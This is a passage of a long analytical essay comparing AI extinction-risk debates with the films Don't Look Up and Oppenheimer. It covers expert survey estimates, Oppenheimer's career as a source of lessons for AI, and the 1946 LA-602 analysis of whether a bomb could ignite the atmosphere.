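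AI researchers are also a different kind of expert from the astronomers in his opening. Astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will go, but Grace and colleagues say they know of no special forecasting skill among AI researchers, whose work is building AI. One of the researchers' 2023 forecasts was badly wrong. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but Klainerman recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The researchers underestimated AI in this case, but that doesn't show that they also underestimated its danger.

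People with other kinds of expertise gave lower numbers. In the journal version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Ezra Karger and others asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events in general), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Karger's question left out disempowerment and set a date, which may explain part of the difference.

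AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but writers were still using the 2023 results well into 2026. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about why they hold their views and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) put a version of the extinction question to an audience before a talk. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The study lists several possible reasons, starting with the fact that the audience had chosen to attend.

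Opinion about what to do may have moved further than opinion about the odds. In 2023, only 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

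### From the comet to AI, one relation at a time

Tegmark's opening replaces the film's 99.78% chance of impact with a 10% chance of extinction. The lower figure is fairer to AI, but it makes the asteroid unrealistic, because astronomers would not split evenly over whether the chance was above or below 10%. They would share their observations, apply the same laws of motion and arrive at about the same figure, then revise it together as better data came in.

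The risk from AI can't be calculated the way a comet's orbit can. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a permanent loss of power. Shendruk calls any such figure "a hunch with a percent sign", because a forecast of rain rests on physics and long records, and nothing similar exists for extinction by AI. Conitzer argues that we lack even a clear framework for thinking about how self-improving AI would turn out.

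This is the worst mismatch between the film and AI risk, since people who ignore the comet look foolish because its orbit is known. The mismatch doesn't show that the risk from AI is small. AI Impacts points out that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about its dangers.

It is less clear whether the analogy holds for visibility. In the film, "Just Look Up" is sensible advice because anyone who looks can see that the comet is coming. People can also see what AI does, and it has become much more impressive since 2023, but they see a capable and useful system and have to infer the danger. Two people who had seen what AI could do by the autumn of 2026 responded differently. Klainerman looked at its results in mathematics and proposed a consortium to give academics better access to it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment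 science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

The comet also has an arrival date, while forecasts for AI keep changing. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. When researchers were asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, the answer was 2116. Changing the wording moved the forecast by about 70 years, so nobody should treat any of these years as a deadline. Some specialists now think the danger is close. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible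 loss of control "in the very near term". The lack of a firm date is awkward for both camps, because people who want to wait can always say that the time has not come, and an uneventful year cannot refute a warning that has no date.

The comet's course is fixed until someone launches a rocket, but people build AI, so the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies and governments decide to build and how carefully they do it. The astronomers Dibiasky and Mindy also have nothing to gain from the comet, while many of the people who warn about AI work for the companies that make it. Tegmark quotes Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. Shendruk is similarly suspicious of the warnings because she thinks insiders who warn of extinction usually benefit from the hype, but neither argument about motives shows how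 likely a catastrophe is.

Tegmark seems to have noticed the problem. In his last paragraph he replaces the asteroid with a cliff that humanity is racing towards, with time left to slow down and turn. The cliff is a better image because it endangers only people who keep moving towards it, so they can avoid it by stopping.

Tegmark admits that researchers have "failed to develop a trustworthy plan" for aligning superintelligence, and the pause he wanted would have given them time to look for one. In the film's terms, he was asking for six months to invent the remedy, the rocket. Not building superintelligence would work without a new invention if everyone complied, but Tegmark concedes that no company can pause alone. Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* was still asking the US government to support work on the tools for a coordinated slowdown, because those tools did not exist.

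The film fits AI best in its plot about the comet's minerals, as the forum reviewers had noticed. People who expect to profit have a reason to play down the danger, whether the risk is 10% or 1%.

But going after the comet's metals means accepting nearly certain death, and pursuing the benefits of AI does not. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 65% said that the current pace of progress, or a faster one, would make them most optimistic. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Because 65% and 38% add up to more than 100%, some researchers must see a serious chance of disaster and still not want to slow down, if the groups who answered each question were alike. They may be badly mistaken, but an astronomer would have no reason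 to want the comet to arrive sooner.

### What a 10% risk justifies

Critics of the comet comparison object most to how it treats disagreement. Tegmark's opening has divided experts, half of whom give the asteroid less than a 10% chance, but his list of replies takes the asteroid's existence for granted. He translates the view that superintelligence is decades away into "It won't hit us for a long time", and doubt that machines can keep improving themselves into "The asteroid will stop before hitting us". Both translations assume what the skeptics dispute. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) put the complaint about Tegmark's campaign more simply, arguing that being able to imagine something terrible doesn't mean it will happen.

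Defenders reply that precautions don't require certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that no objective probability of doom is available, but argues that the risk deserves serious attention when knowledgeable people, including some who built these systems, consider it substantial. People take precautions against much smaller dangers, and few would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. On this view, a sceptic has to show that the risk is close to zero, not just below 10%.

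Some arithmetic shows how far each side is right. Suppose extinction would kill all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is then the probability of extinction multiplied by 8 billion. This is an average over possible futures, not a forecast, since in each future either everyone dies or no one does. Suppose also that a measure would reduce the risk by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%.

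| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the measure | Does "act now" survive? | Is anyone who expects no disaster in denial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.78% (the film) | 7.98 billion | 798 million | Yes, at almost any cost | Yes |
| 10% (Tegmark's opening) | 800 million | 80 million | Yes, even if acting is very costly | No, they would be right nine times in ten |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | Yes, though the costliest measures need good evidence that they work | No |
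| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | Yes for cheap measures such as research; doubtful for a halt | No |

The case for acting now therefore holds even for much lower estimates in the table. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify far more than a few research grants. The defenders are right about this, and Tegmark could have argued for action with a much lower figure. Many researchers appear to reason this way. In 2023 the median respondent gave extinction or something similar a chance of only 5% or 10%, yet 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

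The claim that "whoever disagrees is in denial" holds only in the top row, and the size of the number is only part of the reason. Suppose every astronomer had calculated a 10% chance of impact from the same orbit. A person who hoped for a miss would be reasonable, but a person who insisted that the chance was zero would be in denial. The evidence on AI doesn't determine the odds in that way. Someone who has read the arguments and settles on 1% is disagreeing with Tegmark about the odds, and may even agree with him about much of what to do. The charge of denial fits better when a person refuses to consider the arguments at all, as some people do. People who have never come across the arguments are in a different position, and the 2025 survey of experts suggests that quite a few of them work in the field.

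Sceptics can fairly question whether the small probabilities in the table mean anything, since multiplying by 8 billion makes almost any probability look urgent. In another part of Karger's research, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they were first shown the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would shift that much, because AI researchers are used to numbers and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. If they did, Tegmark's 10% would become 0.00001%, expected deaths would fall from 800 million to 800, and the case for a costly pause would be much weaker.

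## 2023: AI researchers, Christopher Nolan and the "Oppenheimer moment"

People who build AI had been comparing their work to the atomic bomb for years before Tegmark compared AI to an asteroid in April 2023. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" that might recruit many of the 50 or so best people in the field, with a non-profit set up so that the technology would belong to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. By the end of that year Altman, Musk and several others had founded OpenAI.

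Altman was still using the comparison in 2019, at a dinner with the journalist Cade Metz. He said the Manhattan Project had been on the scale of OpenAI, "the level of ambition we aspire to", and paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." Metz described the dinner in a New York Times profile in spring 2023, which the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted. The paraphrase seems to come from Oppenheimer's remark that the deep things in science are found because it was possible to find them. Altman's version is a different claim because a company can choose what technology it builds, whereas physicists could not choose whether uranium atoms split.

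When people asked Geoffrey Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he too used to paraphrase Oppenheimer: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He told The New York Times on 1 May 2023, just after leaving Google, that he no longer says this. Fortune (2023) highlighted the regret he expressed in the same interview. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

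Ten days before the film opened, *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023) described several weeks Roose had spent inside Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees had founded out of concern about safety. Some of its staff compared themselves to modern Oppenheimers, and *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a 1986 history by Richard Rhodes, was popular there. The book was still popular in late 2025, when the employees' book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak, according to *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (Weinberg, August 2026).

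Advance publicity for the film may have put Oppenheimer in some of these people's minds in 2023, but it cannot explain an email from 2015. The film gave the bomb comparison a much bigger audience, and Nolan supplied the catchphrase "Oppenheimer moment".

### What Nolan said about AI

WIRED published Nolan's fullest remarks on AI in June, before the catchphrase "Oppenheimer moment" appeared. Maria Streshinsky interviewed him because people around her kept comparing the present to the mid-1940s. She told him that speaker after speaker on AI at a recent TED conference had mentioned nuclear weapons. One, a technologist who grew up in Los Alamos, had argued that better AI weapons were the only way to keep order in the world.

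Nolan called the bomb "the best analogy" for the danger of releasing a technology without thinking, but he also put the bomb in a class of its own. He said the atomic scientists believed they were revealing a fact of nature, which nobody had created or could hide, and he thought it would be very hard to say that about AI. This difference counts against Altman's paraphrase.

Nolan himself worried less about AI escaping its makers' control than about companies disowning what it did. He said they use algorithms, and now AI, "as a means of evading responsibility for their actions", and that this gets easier the more people believe AI is all-powerful. He saw a real danger in "the abdication of responsibility". He also repeated an argument from the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI's warnings worked as a sales pitch, because everyone wants a product that its makers call too dangerous to release.

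Nolan was unenthusiastic when Streshinsky raised the idea of an international agency for AI. He said that technology companies asking for regulation were playing "the oldest political trick", because they know that elected officials cannot understand the subject, and that they are also used to getting around national rules. Streshinsky suggested that nuclear weapons are in one way less worrying, since a bomb needs particular ingredients, and Nolan agreed. He had read that about 500,000 Americans were involved in making the first one, and the process is so large that a country attempting it is still easy to spot. These facts offer some reassurance about nuclear weapons, but he added, "I don't think any of this applies to AI."

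Nolan's view therefore doesn't support controlling AI the way governments control nuclear material. He may have been too pessimistic about controlling training, because the largest models require enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. His doubt is more convincing for a finished model, which is a computer file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" came a month later. On 13 July Hollywood's actors' union called a strike, joining the writers already picketing, and AI was one of the issues in dispute. Two days later Nolan spoke on a panel after a preview screening in New York. GameSpot's *Chris Nolan Talks "Terrifying Possibilities" Of AI* lists the other panellists as Kai Bird, the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Kip Thorne, and the director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

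The moderator, television journalist Chuck Todd, asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer. Nolan said he hoped so. He said leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment", and were looking to history to learn what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. Used this way, the phrase means a point at which the makers of a powerful technology must face what it may do, but it doesn't specify what they should do next.

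Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* quotes these words under a headline that presents the judgement as Nolan's own. He was repeating what researchers had told him, and he did not name any of them. Roose's account of Anthropic makes his report believable, but it does not show how many researchers felt this way. When Nolan repeated the phrase on NPR's *Fresh Air* in August (the interview appears as Michigan Public's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world*), he referred to "a lot of the researchers" instead of "leading researchers".

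In New York, Nolan again gave his own view on accountability. He predicted that AI will eventually control nuclear weapons and said that if we treat it as separate from the people who program and use it, "then we're doomed". He connected this to the strikes, saying both were ultimately about the duty of people who innovate with technology to stay accountable for it. When Todd asked whether Silicon Valley was thinking along these lines, Nolan replied, "They say that they do," and chuckled.

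Nolan's later remarks added little. Mecklin's *Bulletin* interview with him, published two days after the panel, does not cover AI. He told the news agency AFP that the film was a "warning" as the world grappled with AI, according to Inquirer's *'Oppenheimer' a warning to world on AI, says director Christopher Nolan* (2023). In November he argued briefly with Todd Young, a Republican senator, over AI regulation at an award ceremony in Washington. The next day The Atlantic's Ross Andersen asked him why he had never made a film about AI. Nolan mentioned his brother's television series and said that *2001: A Space Odyssey* more or less covers the subject, Andersen reports in *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology*.

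In these interviews Nolan never explained who would hold the companies accountable. He distrusted their requests for regulation and doubted that politicians could follow the details. That mostly leaves the companies to police themselves, though he had accused them of avoiding responsibility. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, also saw accountability as the lesson and wanted the makers of AI to answer for what it does.

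Altman was disappointed for another reason. The day after the film opened, he wrote on Twitter that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it had failed to. He thought *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook, had done this for start-up founders. The complaint fits the way he had always used the Manhattan Project, as a model of ambition, whereas much of Nolan's film is about what happened after the bomb worked. Two months later, New York Magazine published *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023).

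### Opposite conclusions from the same phrase

Alexander Karp and Alexander Schallenberg both called the arrival of AI weapons an Oppenheimer moment. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the US military. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a New York Times essay published four days after the film opened, Karp (2023) argued that the United States must build these weapons. Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, told a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" (TechCentral, 2024). He wanted governments to regulate the weapons before it was too late.

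Others rejected the comparison. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, denied that AI was having an Oppenheimer moment. In July 2023, Kim and Lesher argued in *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project* that duty and patriotism had driven the atomic scientists, whereas greed was driving AI.

Even Rhodes, whose book did much to spread the comparison, was sceptical. He told Weinberg that AI gave him a sense of déjà vu, because people always fear that a new technology will destroy the world. His example was coal, which preachers called the devil's excrement when the British began burning it in the 17th century. In his view, society slowly surrounds each technology with legal, moral and cultural controls until it becomes ordinary. Coal doesn't fit this reassuring view well, because burning it has damaged the climate.

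People who accepted the comparison still disagreed this much because Oppenheimer's career supports several lessons. He built the atomic bomb, advised the government to use it, tried to put it under international control, opposed the hydrogen bomb and then lost his influence. Speakers usually emphasise one of these episodes, and their choice largely determines what they recommend.

### Building the bomb, 1942–45

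General Groves chose Oppenheimer in the autumn of 1942, and the laboratory at Los Alamos opened the following spring. Many of its leading physicists had fled the Nazis. Mecklin notes that they knew Werner Heisenberg and other able physicists who had stayed in Germany and were working on a bomb there. The case for building the weapon was that otherwise only Hitler would have it.

Karp takes his lesson from these years, praising Oppenheimer's "bias toward action and inquiry" and ending with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to act quickly on the bomb. Karp admits that nobody fully understands the newest AI models and that fears about them are "not unjustified". He wants safeguards on AI's ability to connect itself to power grids, military networks and air traffic control. But he thinks a pause would be a mistake because America's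 adversaries will not join it. He criticises engineers who will write software for placing advertisements but not for the Marines, and he says that Palantir has a stake in the debate.

The history supports Karp only up to a point. Acting quickly made sense in 1939, when Germany might have built a bomb. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because his reason for being there had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, and the project continued. A race can justify a dangerous project while there is a rival, but the people running the project may not stop when the rival drops out. The Soviet Union also got its bomb sooner because a spy, Klaus Fuchs, had passed it designs from Los Alamos. Karp's argument would need evidence about what today's adversaries are doing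 and some account of what would count as a reason to stop.

Szilard's career can support either side of the argument, depending on the year. Karp cites Szilard's 1939 letter as a reason to build. In July 1945, however, Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that he identifies with Szilard, whom Weinberg describes as having conceived the nuclear chain reaction and then pressed to keep it under human control.

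The computer scientist Percy Liang told Roose that developers who truly believe their models are an existential risk should stop making more advanced ones. Roose put such criticisms to Amodei, who answered partly with a version of the wartime argument. He said that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without scruples would build it. He also argued that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Roose found the first argument Amodei's weakest, partly because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure as competition grows. The history of Los Alamos partly supports his doubt, since the people there did not reconsider their work when their original motive disappeared.

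Motives also vary more than Kim and Lesher allow. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who had worked on AI and once at Los Alamos, spoke before a private screening of the film to an audience that included many people in AI. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) recalls meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, the person answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". For that one person, the answer comes close to proving Kim and Lesher's point. But Altman told Metz that he held no stake in OpenAI and drew a salary of about $65,000. Paul Graham, his mentor, suggested that Altman might not need more money, or that he likes power.

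Nielsen advised understanding how the atomic scientists saw their choices at the time before judging them. He noticed that people now defend the Manhattan Project with arguments that most participants hardly considered early on, such as the claim that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace. He considers that claim short-sighted because nuclear weapons have existed for less than one human lifetime.

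### Advising on its use, 1945

In the spring of 1945 the secretary of war set up a committee to advise on the bomb, with a scientific panel made up of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. In June a group of scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, proposed demonstrating the weapon on uninhabited land before using it on a city. Oppenheimer's panel considered this and reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use," it wrote. The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union and other allies about the weapon before it was used. It said that scientists had no special competence on the larger political and military questions.

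Many people who bring up Oppenheimer's remorse leave out that politicians used the bomb roughly as he had advised. Nolan knew this. He told Andersen that Oppenheimer seemed to believe people would not understand the bomb until someone used it, which Nolan called "a pretty extreme rationalization". He said very clever people "can find a way to make anything make sense."

Nolan also rejected Hinton's consoling excuse that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't. He called the objection that Edward Teller would have finished the bomb without Oppenheimer "parallel-universe stuff", and said that in our universe Oppenheimer did it. Hinton may well be right that others would have done his work, since many groups were working on similar ideas. But that doesn't settle whether he is less responsible, and Hinton himself seemed to have doubts.

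In March 2026 the argument moved to who decides how AI is used in war. Anthropic was resisting some of the US military's terms for using its models. *Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), an item in the newsletter AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, summarised an Atlantic article in which Amodei watches the military deploy his creation on its classified networks. Three days later Erik Torenberg, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the film *Oppenheimer* to argue against Anthropic.

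Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, starts from the scene in which Truman tells Oppenheimer that people in Hiroshima care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Nobody at the time doubted that the government would decide how to use the weapon. Torenberg then imagines that a private company, "the McBombalds Corporation", had built it. In mid-1945 its chief executive, Oppenheimer, phones Truman. He offers to stage a public demonstration and to sell a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas, but he refuses to permit its use on Japanese cities. Torenberg doubts that anyone would want such a company to have more say over the bomb than the elected government. He argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, Anthropic is now that company.

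Torenberg uses the comparison more carefully than most. Because Anthropic, unlike Los Alamos, is a private company, he changes the history to make the two cases match. But his imaginary Oppenheimer holds the views of the Chicago scientists. The real one recommended bombing a city and said that scientists had no special claim to decide such things, so he would have agreed with Torenberg. The story also has only one company, whereas several sell advanced AI, so a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another. Torenberg concedes that the answer is not obvious. He is less convincing when he says that the only remaining choice is whom to trust with such weapons, because people were still choosing whether to build more powerful AI, just as Truman's advisers later had a choice about the hydrogen bomb.

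### Seeking international control, 1946

Early in 1946 the State Department asked a small board to work out how the world might control atomic energy, and Oppenheimer was the board's most influential scientist. The board did not think a treaty and inspectors would be enough. Much of the work of making a bomb looks the same as producing nuclear power, so an inspector would have to guess at a country's intentions. The board proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only the safer work to countries. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would warn other governments in time to respond.

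The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June, under which no country could veto the punishment of violators. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs, all of them American, outlawed and destroyed before controls began, while the United States insisted on having the controls first.

Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* argues that officials ignored Oppenheimer's calls for international collaboration, that fear of rival powers prevailed, and that countries should now cooperate to restrain AI. Its account of officials is true of much that came later but unfair about 1946, when the government took a version of his plan to the United Nations. That plan had official backing and still failed because neither rival trusted the other to go first, and a sensible plan for AI could fail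 the same way.

Schallenberg's use of the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" fits this episode best, though he was talking about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying, "We cannot let this moment pass without taking action." The organisers of the Vienna conference used the phrase in their closing summary, where they warned that geopolitical tensions could lead a scientific breakthrough "down a very dangerous path", AFP reported in *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024). More than 1,000 people attended, including officials from 144 countries. According to Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, they strongly supported regulation but did not agree on how to do it.

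AI weapons may be harder to regulate than the nuclear weapons Oppenheimer tried to control. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, and building one required uranium. By April 2024, as TechCentral noted, algorithms and drones were already helping military planners choose targets in Ukraine and Gaza. Nothing in such a weapon is as scarce as uranium was, so it is unclear what an international authority would own. Nolan's doubt about nuclear-style controls seems right here. A narrower rule, such as a ban on letting machines decide to kill, would not need such an authority, but inspectors would have trouble checking whether a person had really made the decision.

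### Opposing the hydrogen bomb, 1949

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. They doubted that the existing design would work and also objected on moral grounds. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that the country's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb, and that holding back would set an example. Truman overruled them in January 1950. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

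This is the closest Oppenheimer came to the pause that Tegmark's institute asked for. Experts who could have helped build a more powerful technology recommended against building it, even though a rival might. It also directly counters Karp's argument, because the committee had considered an adversary that would not stop and still thought restraint was safe. The AI case is harder in one way, because the committee proposed relying on existing weapons, which a country could not do if superintelligence gave a rival an overwhelming advantage.

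Hinton and Karp both quote Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark, but neither connects it to the hydrogen bomb. He made it at his 1954 security hearing, while explaining what had happened to his objections to the bomb. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer testified that he could hardly imagine the committee writing the same report in 1949 if it had known what it learned by early 1951. He said that people go ahead with something technically sweet and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked, as they had with the atomic bomb.

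Karp offers the remark as evidence of a healthy appetite for action, and Hinton used it to excuse his own work, but in context it is closer to an admission. Oppenheimer had objected to the weapon partly on moral grounds, and an elegant engineering solution weakened his opposition. The quotation is especially useful to people who worry about AI researchers because it describes capable people who have serious reservations about a project and lose them when it starts to go well.

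Oppenheimer kept arguing for openness. Nolan told Streshinsky that as the hydrogen bomb programme grew, Oppenheimer gave speeches saying he wished he could tell the public what he knew. He called for "candor". He thought that if people had the facts, they would see that countries had to share information to survive.

### Losing his clearance, 1954

In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly from his advisory work, but he contested the charges. After a hearing of about three weeks, the Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the loss of his clearance in June 1954.

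Nolan's reading of this is pessimistic. Oppenheimer had expected scientists to work out how to regulate nuclear power after the war, and he took the practical approach of working inside the government instead of preaching from outside. "He still got crushed," Nolan told Streshinsky. Nolan thought the authorities were never going to let scientists play that role. In the same answer, he called it disingenuous for today's inventors to say that they need to be regulated. These two points are in tension, because if governments will not let scientists set the rules, asking governments to set them is one of the few useful things an inventor can do, whatever the motive.

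Some people see more than defeat in Oppenheimer's later years. David Nirenberg directs the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Oppenheimer led from 1947 until 1966. According to *Oppenheimer and Society*, Nirenberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal about lessons for AI from the decades Oppenheimer spent thinking about how to protect civilisation from technological dangers. Without a security clearance, Oppenheimer could still write and lecture, but he could no longer see secret information or advise the people who decided on weapons.

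The government could remove Oppenheimer because his influence depended on access that the government controlled. Hinton left his position at Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. Amodei's company, by contrast, owns its models and can refuse to sell them for some uses, which gives him a kind of leverage over the government that Oppenheimer lacked. Torenberg thinks no private company should have that leverage.

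## The fear of igniting the atmosphere and estimates of AI catastrophe

For a short time in 1942, a few physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Nolan told Mecklin that he found this "the most dramatic situation in the history of the world", because the scientists could not completely rule out the danger and went ahead anyway. In 2025 Tegmark used the episode as an analogy for AI and asked companies to calculate the chance of losing control of what they build.

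In *Oppenheimer*, Teller shows a group of theorists in Berkeley a calculation in which the bomb's chain reaction never stops. Oppenheimer takes it to Einstein, who won't check it but tells him that if it is right, he should stop and share the finding with the Nazis so that neither side destroys the world. Hans Bethe, who will lead the theorists at Los Alamos, then calculates that the chance is "near zero". Just before the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi is taking bets on the end of the world, and General Groves asks whether pressing the button might really cause it. When Oppenheimer repeats "near zero" and asks what more he expects from theory alone, Groves says that zero would be nice.

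The real Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who was then his superior, at a lakeside holiday house in Michigan. According to Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer*, Nolan replaced Compton with Einstein because "Einstein is the personality people know". Griffith (2023), in *A Manhattan Project historian comments on 'Oppenheimer'*, could not recall reading that Oppenheimer discussed the problem with Einstein. It was outside Einstein's field, and telling him would have been a serious breach of security. Griffith also thought the film made too much of the debate.

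Bethe's own account supports that criticism. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe called the idea of igniting the atmosphere "absolute nonsense". While Oppenheimer was away seeing Compton, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer too once he returned. Fermi did offer the bet at Trinity, but as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe's worry that morning was that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

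Bethe's date of 1942 for the trip is more likely than the July 1943 date given in some accounts, because *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) places the Berkeley meeting in July 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed.

### Why the air does not burn

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, as in the Sun. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when extreme heat makes them collide hard enough. Teller hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to set off fusion in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This led him to ask whether a bomb might also ignite the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into other elements and release a great deal of energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse, the reaction might spread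 around the world.

The reaction can spread only if each newly heated layer of air produces energy faster than it radiates energy away. A damp log similarly goes out because it loses heat faster than the burning wood supplies it. In very hot air, the nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons radiate energy when they swerve past nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

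Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked through this budget in LA-602, a secret report of August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, although the measured reactions between neutrons and nitrogen were at most about a sixteenth as likely. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure for the possible reactions, and that all of this energy stayed where it could heat the air.

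Even so, the three physicists found that energy losses always exceeded gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", whatever the temperature. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor, which would have to fall below 1 for the air to burn. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees.

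That thin margin applies only to conditions no bomb could create. A fission bomb reaches temperatures roughly a thousand times lower. The hot region would also have to be large, because the reaction products would escape a small one before they could heat it. For a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, one of the cases in the report, heating the nuclei alone would take about a million times the energy that the Trinity bomb released. In a region that large, escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy. This process is called Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer went to see in Michigan.

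Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way than they had analysed. They warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination. They also called for further work, because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental foundations. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain, and even then igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

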